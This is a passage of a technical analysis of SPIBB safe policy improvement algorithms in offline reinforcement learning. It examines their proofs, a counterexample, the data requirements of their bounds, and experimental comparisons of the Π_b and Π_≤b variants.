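The number of runs can still depend on their outcomes, which requires the same union bound over possible counts as for ordinary transitions. A trajectory that stops in the middle of a run also leaves that run without an outcome, and dropping it would make long runs look rarer than they are. This second problem doesn't arise if the dataset contains only complete episodes.

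### The bootstrapped set depends on the data

The definition of each option depends on 𝔅. The proof treats 𝔅 as fixed, although 𝔅 depends on the counts in the same dataset that the algorithm uses to estimate the options.

Suppose the baseline took action a 1,000 times, always reached x₁, and plays c there with probability 0.1. The expected count of c is 100. If N∧ is also 100, c is bootstrapped only in datasets where it occurred fewer than 100 times, and its average count in those is about 92. The recorded runs of o_a in such datasets therefore go through c about 9.2% of the time instead of 10%. M̂ avoids this bias because it uses the baseline's known probability, but it doesn't avoid the earlier problem that a count can carry information about outcomes.

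Another union bound, which the paper doesn't include, fixes this. The argument about independent runs is valid for any fixed 𝔅, and if the error limits hold for every possible 𝔅 at once, they also hold for the one that the data produce. There are 2^(|X||A|) possible sets of state-action pairs, so the union bound adds |X||A| log 2 to the logarithm in ε.

For the grid, this adds about 69 to 24.9, which nearly doubles ε. Keeping ε the same would require a threshold about 3.8 times as high. For any number of states, ε grows by a factor of at most √(1 + |A|), which is 2.24 for four actions. The addition covers every possible dependence, so it is probably far larger than necessary.

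The limits in Proposition 1 hold for the semi-MDP estimated from recorded runs, given complete episodes and the union bounds over counts and sets. An algorithm that optimised in that semi-MDP instead of M̂ would have a bound of the same form as Theorem 2, with an ε about twice as large for the grid. The published proof for Π_b-SPIBB leaves the difference between the two estimates unresolved.

### The first steps of a trajectory

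An episode doesn't have to begin with a free action, so the proof needs one more option. The void option o_∅ starts in the initial state and follows the bootstrapped part of the baseline until the first free action. A policy's performance is the value of this option, but Proposition 1 covers only options that start with a free pair. The dataset contains one run of o_∅ per trajectory, and the theorem doesn't require a minimum number of trajectories.

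This gap makes Theorem 2 false as stated. The following counterexample is not from the SPIBB papers. Every state has two actions, and the baseline picks each with probability 0.5. In the initial state, both actions lead to y with probability 0.1 and to z with probability 0.9, and the agent then stays in that state forever. In y, one action earns 1 point per step and the other earns nothing. In z, both actions earn nothing. γ is 0.9, and V_max is 10.

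The dataset is a single trajectory of a million steps. With probability 10%, the first step leads to y, and the dataset then contains about 500,000 observations of each action there. The best policy in y is worth 10 and the baseline 5. Because the only recorded first step led to y, that transition has probability 1 in M̂, and the estimated gain is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The true gain is a tenth of that, 0.45. With N∧ = 400,000 and δ = 0.05, the error allowance is about 2.5, so the theorem certifies an improvement of at least 2 points. This claim is wrong in 10% of datasets, twice the failure rate δ allows.

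The theorem also requires at least N∧ trajectories, so that ε covers the void option too. This condition is usually easy to meet when each patient or customer provides a separate trajectory, but a machine that has been running without interruption for years could provide too few.

The simpler claim that the loss is at most the error allowance does not depend on the void option, even with few trajectories. The new policy and the baseline behave identically until the first free action. From then on, the new policy can lose at most the allowance in the true MDP, because in M̂ it is at least as good as the baseline from every state. Scholl and colleagues leave out the estimated gain and state this simpler bound for every starting state. The example does not contradict their version.

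## How much data does the bound need before it is informative?

If V_max = 1, returns lie between −1 and 1, so one policy can be at most 2 worse than another. For a grid with 25 states and 4 actions, the bound on the loss in Theorem 2 stays above 2 until every optimised state-action pair has about 80,000 observations. Lowering the bound to 0.1 takes about 32 million observations per pair.

They come from the error allowance, the first term of ζ:

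(4V_max / (1 − γ)) × √( (2/N∧) × log( 2|X||A|2^|X| / δ ) )

With γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.1, the fraction in front of the square root is 4/0.05 = 80 and the logarithm is 24.93. At N∧ = 10, the allowance is 80 × √(2 × 24.93/10) = 80 × 2.23, or about 179.

| Threshold N∧ | Error allowance |
|---|---|
| 10 | 179 |
| 20 | 126 |
| 100 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 18 |
| 10,000 | 5.6 |
| 80,000 | 2.0 |
| 8 million | 0.2 |
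| 32 million | 0.1 |

The theorem subtracts the estimated gain from the allowance, but this gain is at most 2, so it hardly reduces ζ at low thresholds. At N∧ = 20, ζ is still at least 124.

To find the threshold for a given allowance, set the estimated gain to zero and solve for N∧:

N∧ = 32V_max² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × log( 2|X||A|2^|X| / δ )

For ζ = 2, this is 3,200 × 24.93, or about 80,000. For ζ = 0.1, it is 1.28 million × 24.93, or 31.9 million.

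In the grid experiment of *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, reaching the goal is worth 1 point and everything else is worth 0. The baseline scores 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. A new policy can therefore lose at most 0.4 points, and the allowance falls below 0.4 only at 2 million observations per optimised pair. Certifying an improvement takes more data. Even if the estimate from M̂ were correct and showed the full gain of 0.2, the allowance would have to be smaller than 0.2, which takes 8 million observations per pair. The policy can change only in states with at least two free actions, so some square would need at least 16 million visits.

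### How the requirement scales

Halving the allowance takes four times as many observations, because the allowance shrinks with the square root of N∧.

A longer horizon increases the data requirement just as sharply. Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 makes 1/(1 − γ) five times as large and the requirement 25 times as large, or about 800 million observations for an allowance of 0.1. If V_max also grows in proportion to the horizon, the requirement is 625 times as large, or about 20 billion observations.

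Each additional state adds log 2 ≈ 0.69 to the logarithm, so the number of observations required per optimised pair grows roughly in proportion to the number of states. It is 100 million with 100 states and 902 million with 1,000 states.

Higher confidence requires comparatively little extra data. Lowering the failure probability δ from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the requirement from 31.9 million to 37.8 million, and lowering it to one in a million raises the requirement to 46.6 million.

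### What researchers do with the threshold instead

According to *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, N∧ should be large enough to ensure safety and small enough to ensure improvement. On datasets of ordinary size, no threshold achieves both if "safety" means a useful value of ζ. The paper's experiments use thresholds such as 10 and 20, and later researchers also tune N∧ for performance. *More for Less* attributes this practice to the size of the theoretical requirement, and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* still called the necessary counts "prohibitively large" in 2026.

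A user can compute ζ by putting the tuned threshold back into the formula, but the result only guarantees that the new policy is at most 126 points worse than the baseline. The largest possible loss is 2, so this guarantee doesn't help the user decide whether to deploy the policy.

The same problem affects a remark in the 2019 paper about its random MDPs, which have 50 states. For a strong baseline and N∧ = 10, the paper says that a loss of half the distance between the baseline and the best policy is "actually predicted by the theory". The error allowance there is about 234, while all returns lie between 0 and 1, so the bound allows every possible loss, including this one.

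### A test of the bounds

Scholl and colleagues tested whether safety bounds can be useful in practice. In their benchmark, Wet Chicken, a boat moves on a river with 25 positions and five available actions. The boat earns more the closer it gets to a waterfall, but if it goes over, it starts again upstream. With γ = 0.95, returns lie between 0 and 80. The baseline tries to reach the middle of the river and stay there, but it chooses a random action 20% of the time. Its performance is 29.5.

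For this test, each algorithm's settings were chosen to give a meaningful bound rather than the best performance. For Π_b-SPIBB, the goal was to bound the loss at 8 points, which requires N∧ = 1,832,114. The longest dataset had a million steps, so no state-action pair could have reached that threshold. Π_b-SPIBB would always have returned the baseline, so it was left out of the experiment.

The true requirement is higher than the reported number, which corresponds to δ = 0.95 rather than the stated δ = 0.05. With δ = 0.05, the threshold is 2.07 million. The calculation also sets V_max to about 20, which limits the expected return once the scale is shifted to centre on zero. Theorem 2 defines V_max as a limit on the return itself, which is 40 on that scale, and using that value raises the threshold to 8.3 million.

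That left DUIPI, which lowers the values of uncertain actions, and Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, their corrected version of soft baseline bootstrapping. Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB multiplies each change in an action's probability by the error limit for that action and caps the sum of these products in each state, here at 0.01. The guaranteed maximum loss is then 0.01 × 40/0.05 = 8 points. They ran it with an error limit from Hoeffding's inequality and with one by Maurer and Pontil, which is tighter when there are enough recorded returns and they vary little.

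The table gives the mean performance over the worst 1% of 10,000 runs (1%-CVaR). Both versions of the soft algorithm guarantee 29.5 − 8 = 21.5 points at every dataset size, so only DUIPI's guarantee has its own column.

| Steps in dataset | DUIPI's guarantee | DUIPI | Soft, Maurer and Pontil | Soft, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 25.2 | 29.7 | 29.6 | 29.6 |
| 10,000 | 26.5 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 29.7 |
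| 50,000 | 28.2 | 29.7 | 30.3 | 30.1 |
| 100,000 | 29.5 | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.4 |
| 500,000 | 37.2 | 37.7 | 33.7 | 31.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 37.6 | 38.0 | 35.4 | 32.1 |

The bounds were supposed to hold in at least 99% of runs and held in all of them. Scholl and colleagues take this as a sign that the bounds may be too loose.

The soft algorithm has no threshold, so it can use datasets that are far too small for Π_b-SPIBB. With 10,000 observations of each of two actions, the Hoeffding version can already move about 11% of the probability from one action to the other. However, its guarantee is fixed at 8 points below the baseline, so it never certifies an improvement. Halving the cap raises the guaranteed performance to 25.5, but with a million steps it lowers the Hoeffding version's 1%-CVaR from 32.1 to 30.9. The guarantee also requires independent returns, which one long trajectory doesn't provide.

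Only DUIPI certified a clear improvement, with a bound of 37.2 at 500,000 steps. That bound depends on approximations, though, because DUIPI assumes a normal distribution and ignores correlations between its estimates.

### Replacing 2^|X|

*More for Less* reduces the requirement by improving the proof. Its chains of two-way choices, described in the previous section, leave each choice with only two outcomes, so 2² = 4 replaces 2^|X|. The chains add intermediate states, up to |X|²|A| states in total, and the union bound has to cover all of them. The logarithm becomes

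log( 8|X|²|A|² / δ )

The data requirement in the new formula grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of the number itself. The chains exist only in the proof, so the algorithm doesn't change, and the user calculates ζ or N∧ with the new formula. The requirement is lower whenever 2^|X| is greater than 4|X||A|, which with four actions means seven or more states.

A second version also replaces the exponential inequality with an interval calculated from the beta distribution, which describes how likely each possible bias of a coin is after a series of tosses. This lowers the data requirement further, but it assumes a uniform prior for each two-way choice, so the stated confidence is Bayesian.

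The next table gives the threshold for an allowance of 0.1, calculated from the three formulas with the same settings as before.

| States | Original bound | Two-successor bound | Beta bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 31.9 million | 17.4 million | 12.5 million |
| 100 | 100.2 million | 20.9 million | 15.9 million |
| 1,000 | 902 million | 26.8 million | 21.6 million |

For 100 states, the two-successor bound needs 4.8 times fewer observations than the original. *More for Less* gives a factor of 10 at around a hundred states, but by its own formulas the factor reaches 10 at about 250 states. The paper also calls more than 10 million observations per state-action pair infeasible in practice.

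Its experiments therefore start from a tuned threshold, compute the ζ that the original formula gives for it, and run SPIBB again with the lower thresholds that give the same ζ under the new formulas. In the grid, a threshold of 100 becomes 55 under the two-successor bound. With the beta bound, the policy began to improve on datasets about half as large. This is evidence that SPIBB needs less data to improve when the threshold is lower, but the matched values of ζ are uninformative, with an allowance of 56 points for a threshold of 100.

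The proof of the two-successor bound also has a gap. It counts two outcomes for each option, where an option is the longer course of action that begins with a free action. But the proof treats every choice inside a chain as bootstrapped, so an option never stops inside the chain and can end in any of the action's original successors. If an action leads to each of 100 states with equal probability, the formula of Qian and colleagues gives an average L1 error of about 0.079 in its estimated transition probabilities after 10,000 observations, which exceeds the two-successor limit of 0.057. The bound on performance may still be true, because a policy's value can be accurate even when these probabilities are not, but the published argument doesn't establish it.

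### Work since 2023

In 2025, *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* described the beta bound as the best known. The paper's formula for the threshold under the two-successor bound has ζ where it should have ζ², so at ζ = 0.1 it gives a tenth of the correct value.

The paper keeps the bound unchanged and tries to use the data more efficiently. If the user knows that several state-action pairs have the same transition probabilities, the algorithm adds their counts together. In the grid, the 36 moves from the nine inner squares all slip in the same way. With pooling, the 12.5 million observations that the beta bound requires could come from all 36 pairs, an average of about 350,000 each. A separate step removes actions that cannot be optimal under any transition probabilities.

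The paper argues that pooling preserves the guarantee because it only merges identical random experiments. That is correct for the transition probabilities, but the proof for Π_b-SPIBB also depends on what happened after each free action. Suppose the baseline almost never moves up from a certain inner square, and the dataset contains no such move. Pooling can make the move free anyway. The move may lead to a square that doesn't appear in the data, where the baseline often takes an action whose probabilities no other pair shares. M̂ has no information about where that action leads, so the new policy may visit that square much more often than the baseline did, even if the action leads to disaster. Without pooling, the move is free only if the dataset contains at least N∧ examples of it, which also show what tends to follow.

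*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses the dataset to exclude actions with too high a risk of reaching states the user has marked as unsafe. The improvement guarantee still comes from SPIBB, now within the restricted process, and the paper doesn't derive a tighter ζ for it.

### Where the looseness comes from

The following calculation changes parts of the original formula to show how much each one adds to the data requirement, using the 25-state grid and an allowance of 0.1. The changed versions are not proven bounds.

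| Version of the formula | Observations per optimised pair |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.9 million |
| No union bound over the 100 pairs | 26.0 million |
| 4 possible successors instead of 25 | 13.3 million |
| Factor of 2 instead of 4 | 8.0 million |
| Factor of 1 instead of 4 | 2.0 million |
| No union bound, 4 successors and a factor of 1 | 460,000 |
| The same with a horizon of 1 instead of 20 | 1,150 |

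The union bound over state-action pairs adds little to the data requirement because the number of pairs enters only through a logarithm. Allowing for every possible set of successors adds more, even though a move in the grid leads to at most four squares. Options can end in more places than single moves, so a real proof would reduce the requirement by less than the table suggests.

The factor of 4 is the product of two doublings. The first allows for M̂ both overestimating the new policy and underestimating the baseline by the maximum amount. This is pessimistic because both policies are evaluated in the same model, so errors cancel out in any part of the process that both use equally often. The second comes from bounding reward errors and transition errors separately. The argument in the previous section removes it, but only if V_max = R_max/(1 − γ). In the grid, that would mean raising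 V_max from 1 to 20, which would loosen the bound far more than removing the doubling would tighten it.

The horizon adds the most to the data requirement. The proof assumes that every decision adds the maximum error and that decisions continue forever, which with discounting amounts to 20 decisions. In the grid, episodes end at the goal, so a policy with performance ρ makes (1 − γρ)/(1 − γ) discounted decisions, or 8.6 for the best policy and 12.4 for the baseline. Using these numbers would reduce the requirement from 31.9 million to about 8.8 million, but the user would have to know them or have reliable bounds on them.

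The assumed error per decision is also much too large. If the L1 error is ε, M̂ puts ε/2 of the probability on the wrong successors. The proof assumes that this probability moves between a state worth 1 and a state worth −1, which changes the value by ε. In the grid, the possible successors of a decision are at most two moves apart, and their values differ by only about 0.1. The value therefore changes by at most about 0.05ε, a twentieth of what the proof assumes. A bound that used this smaller change would need roughly 400 times fewer observations for the transition part of the error.

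## What does Π_≤b-SPIBB change, and why does the proof not cover it?

Π_b-SPIBB gives every bootstrapped action exactly its baseline probability. Π_≤b-SPIBB treats that probability as a ceiling instead:

π(a|x) ≤ π_b(a|x) for every (x, a) in 𝔅

Π_≤b is the set of all policies that satisfy this constraint. The algorithm searches this set for the policy with the highest performance in M̂, using the same counts, threshold and model as Π_b-SPIBB. It can lower a rare action's probability, even to zero, but cannot raise it above the baseline's.

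*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* gives two reasons for wanting this freedom when the baseline is already close to optimal. Actions that such a baseline seldom takes are likely to be bad, and some of them occur only because the baseline was exploring. Π_b-SPIBB copies all of these actions, while the variant that bans every rare action also drops the good ones. Π_≤b-SPIBB drops only the rare actions that look bad in M̂.

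### The improvement step

The procedure is policy iteration as before, with a different improvement step, which the paper calls Algorithm 2. In each state, it works as follows:

1. Sort the actions from the highest estimated value to the lowest, and start with a probability of 1 to hand out.
2. If the next action is bootstrapped, give it its baseline probability and go on to the following one.
3. If the next action is free, give it all the probability that is left and stop.

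Any action further down the list gets zero probability. In the earlier four-action state, a₄ comes first with an estimate of 4. It is bootstrapped, so it gets its baseline probability of 0.2. The next action, a₃, is free and gets the remaining 0.8. The algorithm stops there, so a₂ and a₁ get zero.

| Action | Estimated value Q | In 𝔅? | Baseline | Π_b-SPIBB | Π_≤b-SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
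| a₁ | 1 | yes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| a₂ | 2 | no | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| a₃ | 3 | no | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| a₄ | 4 | yes | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Estimated value of the state | | | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

The two algorithms differ only in how they treat a₁. Π_≤b-SPIBB moves its 0.1 probability to a₃, which raises the estimated value of the state by 0.1 × (3 − 1) = 0.2. Under Π_≤b-SPIBB, a rare action keeps all of its baseline probability if its estimate is above that of the best free action, and loses all of it if its estimate is below. If the estimate for a₁ had been 3.01 instead of 1, a₁ would have kept its 0.1.

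If every action in a state is bootstrapped, Π_≤b-SPIBB must copy the baseline, as Π_b-SPIBB does, because the baseline probabilities are upper limits that sum to 1. If exactly one action is not bootstrapped, Π_b-SPIBB still can't change anything, but Π_≤b-SPIBB can move probability from the bootstrapped actions to that one. Π_≤b-SPIBB can therefore change the policy in a state after N∧ visits instead of 2N∧.

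In the earlier example with states x and y, Π_b-SPIBB had to keep the rare action in y and reached an estimated performance of 7.2. Π_≤b-SPIBB drops that action and reaches 9, the same as an unconstrained search.

Actions that never occur in the data need more care under Π_≤b-SPIBB than under Π_b-SPIBB, because the published code gives them a default value of 0, which determines whether the algorithm keeps them. If the best free action has a positive value, the algorithm drops every untried action in that state. If all returns are negative, as in a task where every step has a negative reward, untried actions rank first and keep their baseline probability. In a process that never ends, adding the same constant to every reward can therefore change whether the algorithm keeps untried actions, even though it doesn't change which policy is best.

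### A higher score in the model

Π_≤b-SPIBB still converges. The workshop version of *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* states that its convergence theorem also applies to this variant. The paper's semi-MDP proof doesn't directly cover it, but the argument for ordinary policy iteration does, because the constraint still applies to each state separately and Algorithm 2 finds the best allowed probabilities for the current estimates. With four actions, Algorithm 2 has at most eight possible results per state, so the search through at most 8²⁵ policies in the grid must end.

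Every policy in Π_b also belongs to Π_≤b, because a probability equal to the baseline's is also at most the baseline's. The best policy in the larger set can't score lower in M̂ than the best one in the smaller set. If π_≤ is the policy that Π_≤b-SPIBB returns, then

ρ(π_b, M̂) ≤ ρ(π_spibb, M̂) ≤ ρ(π_≤, M̂) ≤ ρ(π_Basic, M̂)

This ordering doesn't hold in M*. Basic RL, the method SPIBB was meant to make safe, has the highest score in M̂ on every dataset. A larger set of policies contains more good policies, but also more that look good only because of errors in M̂.

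Suppose a rare action and the best free action are both worth 3, and the baseline takes the rare action with probability 0.2. The rare action's estimate is equally likely to be 4 or 2, and the free action's estimate is correct. Π_b-SPIBB takes the rare action 20% of the time in either case, so it estimates the state's value as 3.2 or 2.8, which is right on average. Π_≤b-SPIBB takes the rare action 20% of the time when its estimate is 4 and never when it is 2. It therefore estimates the state's value as 3.2 or 3.0, which is 0.1 too high on average. Basic RL estimates it as 4 or 3, which is 0.5 too high on average. Π_≤b-SPIBB thus overestimates values as Basic RL does, though by less, and this can draw the policy towards such states.

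For the same reason, the formula for ζ in Theorem 2 does not apply to the estimated gain of π_≤. Using it would give a result at least as favourable as the one for Π_b-SPIBB, but part of any extra gain may come from estimates that the error allowance does not cover.

### Where the proof breaks

The proof for Π_b-SPIBB turns every policy into a choice between options, which follow the baseline through rare actions. The probability of choosing an option is the policy's probability of taking that option's free action, divided by β, the baseline's total probability on the free actions. In the four-action state, β is 0.7 and Π_≤b-SPIBB takes a₃ with probability 0.8, so the probability of choosing a₃'s option would have to be 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14. This exceeds 1, so no policy in the semi-MDP corresponds to this one.

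The recorded runs show the same mismatch. In the earlier example, 1,000 uses of action a led to x₁, where the baseline took c ten times and b otherwise. Suppose c gave 0 points all ten times, although it gives 50 on average. Its estimated value is then below b's 10 points, so Π_≤b-SPIBB drops it. Ten of the 1,000 recorded runs of a's option pass through c, but none would under the new policy. Proposition 1 bounds the error for the option in the data, but the new policy no longer follows that option.

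Dropping an action also requires comparing its estimated value with those of the other actions, which Π_b-SPIBB never does for actions with few observations. In the four-action state, suppose a₁ is worth 10 but its few observations suggest 1, and the other estimates are correct. The baseline is then worth 3.5, the Π_b-SPIBB policy 3.9 and the Π_≤b-SPIBB policy 3.2. In M̂, the Π_≤b-SPIBB policy gains 0.6 over the baseline, but it actually loses 0.3. Under Π_b-SPIBB, the error in a₁ cancels out within the state because the policy and the baseline give a₁ the same probability.

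Lemma 2, the step of the proof that compares two policies, therefore covers π_≤ only if π_≤ keeps every rare action at its baseline probability. A user can check this after training. If so, π_≤ belongs to Π_b and is the best policy in that set, so Theorem 2 applies to it under the same conditions as before.

### How much can a wrong cut cost?

A failed proof doesn't show that the algorithm is dangerous. The smallest useful example has one state and one-step episodes. Action a₁ always gives a reward of 0.5, and the baseline takes it with probability 0.95. Action a₂ gives a reward of either 1 or 0, and the baseline takes it with probability 0.05. The dataset contains 19 uses of a₁ and one of a₂, and N∧ is 10, so only a₂ is bootstrapped.

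If a₂ gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, the baseline's performance is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.52. If the single trial gave 0, Π_≤b-SPIBB drops a₂ and its performance is 0.50. If a₂ instead gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1, the baseline's performance is 0.48, and dropping a₂ improves on it by 0.02. Π_b-SPIBB always copies the baseline here because it has only one free action.

| Chance that a₂ pays 1 | Result of the one trial | Chance of this result | Baseline and Π_b-SPIBB | Π_≤b-SPIBB |
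|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 10% | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 1 | 90% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 10% | 0 | 90% | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 1 | 10% | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Π_≤b-SPIBB can wrongly drop a₂, but a lucky trial can't make it take a₂ more often than the baseline does. If a₂ always gave a reward of 1, dropping it would lower the expected reward by 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, the most that Π_≤b-SPIBB can lose here. Basic RL would switch to a₂ entirely after one lucky trial, which would lower the expected reward by nearly 0.475 if a₂ almost never gave a reward.

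In general, the loss from dropping a rare action is its baseline probability times the amount by which its true value exceeds that of the free action replacing it. We have reason to expect this product to be small when the baseline collected the data, because an action's expected count is then the number of visits to the state times the action's baseline probability. If a state has 10,000 visits and an action has fewer than ten uses, the baseline probability is probably around 0.1% or less. This argument is informal and can fail in several ways.

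One case is a state with few visits. Below N∧ visits, the policy can't change there, but just above that number, an action with fewer than N∧ uses can still make up a large share of the visits. With N∧ = 10 and 19 visits, one action may have ten uses and the other nine. The algorithm can then drop the action with nine uses, even though the baseline takes it almost half the time. It may also send the agent to this state much more often than the baseline did.

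The argument also fails if a policy other than the baseline collected the data. An action that the baseline takes 30% of the time may then never occur in the dataset, and dropping it affects 30% of the decisions in that state.

Small losses can also add up over an episode. Scholl and colleagues use a formula that gives the exact difference between two policies in the same process:

ρ(π, M) − ρ(π_b, M) = Σ_x d(x) Σ_a ( π(a|x) − π_b(a|x) ) Q(x, a)

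Here d(x) is the expected discounted number of visits to x under the new policy, and Q gives the true action values under the baseline. The sum of d(x) over all x is at most 1/(1 − γ), or 20 for γ = 0.95, so a loss at each decision can add up to as much as 20 times the loss at a single decision.

For example, consider a process with a single state and γ = 0.95, where waiting gives a reward of 0.1 and leads back to the same state. Action c ends the episode and gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, so its expected reward is 10. The baseline takes c 2% of the time, and its performance is 4.3. Suppose the dataset contains three uses of c and about 150 waits. With probability 0.9³, or 73%, all three uses gave no reward. Π_≤b-SPIBB then drops c and waits forever, which yields 0.1/0.05 = 2, less than half of the baseline's performance. The loss per decision is only 0.02 × (10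 − 4.2) ≈ 0.12, but the discounted sum over all steps multiplies it by 1/(1 − γ) = 20.

This mistake is likely because the large reward is rare. An action that usually yields nothing and occasionally yields a lot will look worthless in most small samples. Emergency measures and inspections can have this pattern, since they are mostly unnecessary but sometimes prevent a large loss.

The formula also gives a limit that a user could calculate. Take the policy that restores every dropped action to its baseline probability and otherwise makes the same choices as π_≤. This policy belongs to Π_b, so the original proof covers it. If the dropped probabilities add up to at most m in every state, π_≤ is worse than this policy by at most

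2mV_max / (1 − γ)

The SPIBB papers do not state this limit. With V_max = 1 and γ = 0.95, it is 2 for m = 0.05, which rules nothing out, and 0.04 for m = 0.001. A cautious user could therefore let the algorithm drop only actions whose total share is very small. The error allowance for the policy in Π_b would still have to be added to this limit.

If the company or hospital repeats the process with new data, any action whose probability has dropped to zero stays there, including one cut by mistake. In the one-step example where a₂ gives a reward 90% of the time, the expected reward under Π_≤b-SPIBB stays at 0.50, while Π_b-SPIBB keeps taking a₂ 5% of the time. After about 200 more episodes, a₂ has around ten uses and becomes free, so the expected reward under Π_b-SPIBB can rise from 0.52 to 0.90. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* therefore suggests that Π_b-SPIBB may be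 the better choice when the dataset keeps growing.

### Can the proof be repaired?

The beginnings of an option's recorded runs describe a policy that drops rare actions, but the full runs don't. The following sketch is not from the SPIBB papers and is not a published theorem.

In the example with b and c, if we cut each recorded run of action a short when the baseline takes c, all 1,000 shortened runs end in x₁, as they would under the new policy. The cut doesn't distort the sample, because the baseline chose between b and c only after reaching x₁. This also works when the policy drops some rare actions and keeps others. A shortened run continues through the kept actions, which have their baseline probabilities, and ends when the baseline takes any other action. At that point, the new policy takes its preferred free action. Each free action has at least N∧ shortened runs, so the limit from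 Hoeffding's inequality still applies.

The actions the algorithm drops depend on the data, so the limit has to hold for every possible set of kept actions. The proof for Π_b-SPIBB already required a union bound over sets of state-action pairs, and that bound covers these sets too.

Lemma 1 then applies to both the new policy and the baseline, which drops nothing, and gives an error allowance of the same form as in Theorem 2. The baseline belongs to Π_≤b, so the best policy in that set has an estimated gain of at least zero. This last step fails for the variant that bans all rare actions, because that variant's set of policies usually doesn't include the baseline, so its best policy can be worse than the baseline even in the model.

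The sketch has the same gaps as the proof for Π_b-SPIBB, including the difference between M̂ and a model estimated from recorded runs. Even with these gaps closed, the bound would need more data than the published Theorem 2 does, because the extra union bound makes ε larger. It would also not rule out the large loss in the waiting example, because V_max is at least 100 there and the allowance is far above any possible loss.

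### Later theoretical work

Scholl and colleagues describe Π_≤b-SPIBB as a heuristic relaxation without any theoretical safety. However, their theorem for soft baseline bootstrapping can cover some of its policies, because it applies to any policy that meets two conditions, whatever algorithm produced it. One is the cap from Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, which requires the error-weighted changes in probability in every state to add up to at most some number κ.

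Second, the new policy must look at least as good as the baseline in every state when both are judged by the average returns the baseline received after each action. If these returns are independent, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most κ/(1 − γ) times the largest possible return.

The one-step example meets both conditions when the trial of a₂ gave a reward of 0. With δ = 0.05, the error limits are 0.68 for a₁ and 2.96 for a₂. Each probability changes by 0.05, so κ is 0.05 × (0.68 + 2.96) ≈ 0.18. Because an episode has one step, the factor 1/(1 − γ) disappears and the theorem limits the loss to 0.18. The true loss is 0.02.

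Longer problems often violate the second condition, because later rounds of policy iteration no longer evaluate actions by their value under the baseline. In the example with x and y, the final policy goes right from x because it also behaves better in y. Going right has a value of only 2.7 under the baseline, less than the baseline's average of 3.85, so the theorem doesn't apply, even though the policy may be a large improvement.

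Scholl and colleagues also applied the idea behind Π_≤b-SPIBB to the soft method. The constraint in their Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB counts only increases in probability, so making an uncertain action less likely adds nothing to the total. In the one-step example, dropping a₂ would add 0.05 × 0.68 ≈ 0.03 instead of 0.18. They state that this version is not provably safe either.

Recent theory has mostly built on the equality constraint, which keeps the baseline's probability for every uncertain pair. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* uses this constraint, and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* presents SPIBB with it. Π_≤b-SPIBB itself appears to have no published safety bound or counterexample, although a less prominent paper may contain either.

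## How safe are the two algorithms in experiments?

In the experiments that Laroche and colleagues published in 2019, both algorithms nearly always matched or beat the baseline. Π_≤b-SPIBB, which has no safety proof, usually did better than Π_b-SPIBB, but it did slightly worse when a random policy collected the data. Later studies have mostly tested Π_b-SPIBB alone. As a result, much of the evidence on Π_≤b-SPIBB dates from 2019.

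### How the experiments measure safety

Researchers who build a process know its true probabilities, so they can calculate how well a new policy performs in it. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche and colleagues generated a dataset, trained a policy on it with each algorithm, and calculated each policy's performance in M*. They repeated this 100,000 times for each dataset size, with γ = 0.95.

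The experiments measure the mean performance and the 1%-CVaR (conditional value at risk), which here is the average of the lowest 1,000 results. If this average is at least as high as the baseline's performance, fewer than 1% of the policies were worse than the baseline. Otherwise, all of the lowest 1,000 results would be below the baseline, and so would their average.

The 1%-CVaR can be above the baseline even when rarer failures occur. Suppose the baseline scores 0.40 and, among the worst 1% of policies, the lowest 100 score 0.10 and the other 900 score 0.45. The 1%-CVaR is then 0.415, above the baseline, although one dataset in a thousand led to a policy with only a quarter of the baseline's performance.

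### The gridworld

The first experiment uses the version of the slippery 5 × 5 grid in which the only reward is 1 point at the goal. On this grid, the baseline scores 0.4 and the best policy scores 0.6. The datasets range from 10 to 10,000 trajectories, and the conference slides for *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* show thresholds from 5 to 100.

Ten trajectories are very little data. A baseline with this score needs at least 19 moves on average to reach the goal, since 0.95¹⁸ is about 0.4. Ten trajectories therefore contain around 200 moves, or about two for each of the 96 state-action pairs outside the goal square.

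The 1%-CVaR of Π_≤b-SPIBB didn't fall below the baseline at any threshold or dataset size. That of Π_b-SPIBB fell slightly below it only with low thresholds and 10 trajectories. This is probably because, with N∧ = 5, an action becomes free after five observations, so one or two lucky outcomes can make it look best. At higher thresholds, 10 trajectories leave hardly any free actions, so the algorithm mostly copies the baseline.

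Raising the threshold made both algorithms more cautious. With N∧ = 20, both were safe and came close to the best policy on large datasets. Overall, Π_≤b-SPIBB did better than Π_b-SPIBB. In this grid, the actions that a decent baseline rarely takes are mostly moves away from the goal, so Π_≤b-SPIBB usually gains by dropping them. This gain can make up for mistakes elsewhere.

Laroche and colleagues compared Π_b-SPIBB and Π_≤b-SPIBB with four other methods, including reward-adjusted MDP (RaMDP), high-confidence policy improvement (HCPI) and Robust MDP. RaMDP lowers the reward of rarely observed state-action pairs. HCPI trains candidate policies on one part of the data and uses the rest to estimate a lower limit on their performance. Robust MDP searches for the policy with the best worst-case performance among the plausible MDPs.

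| Algorithm | Mean performance | Worst 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Π_≤b-SPIBB | Among the two best | Above the baseline |
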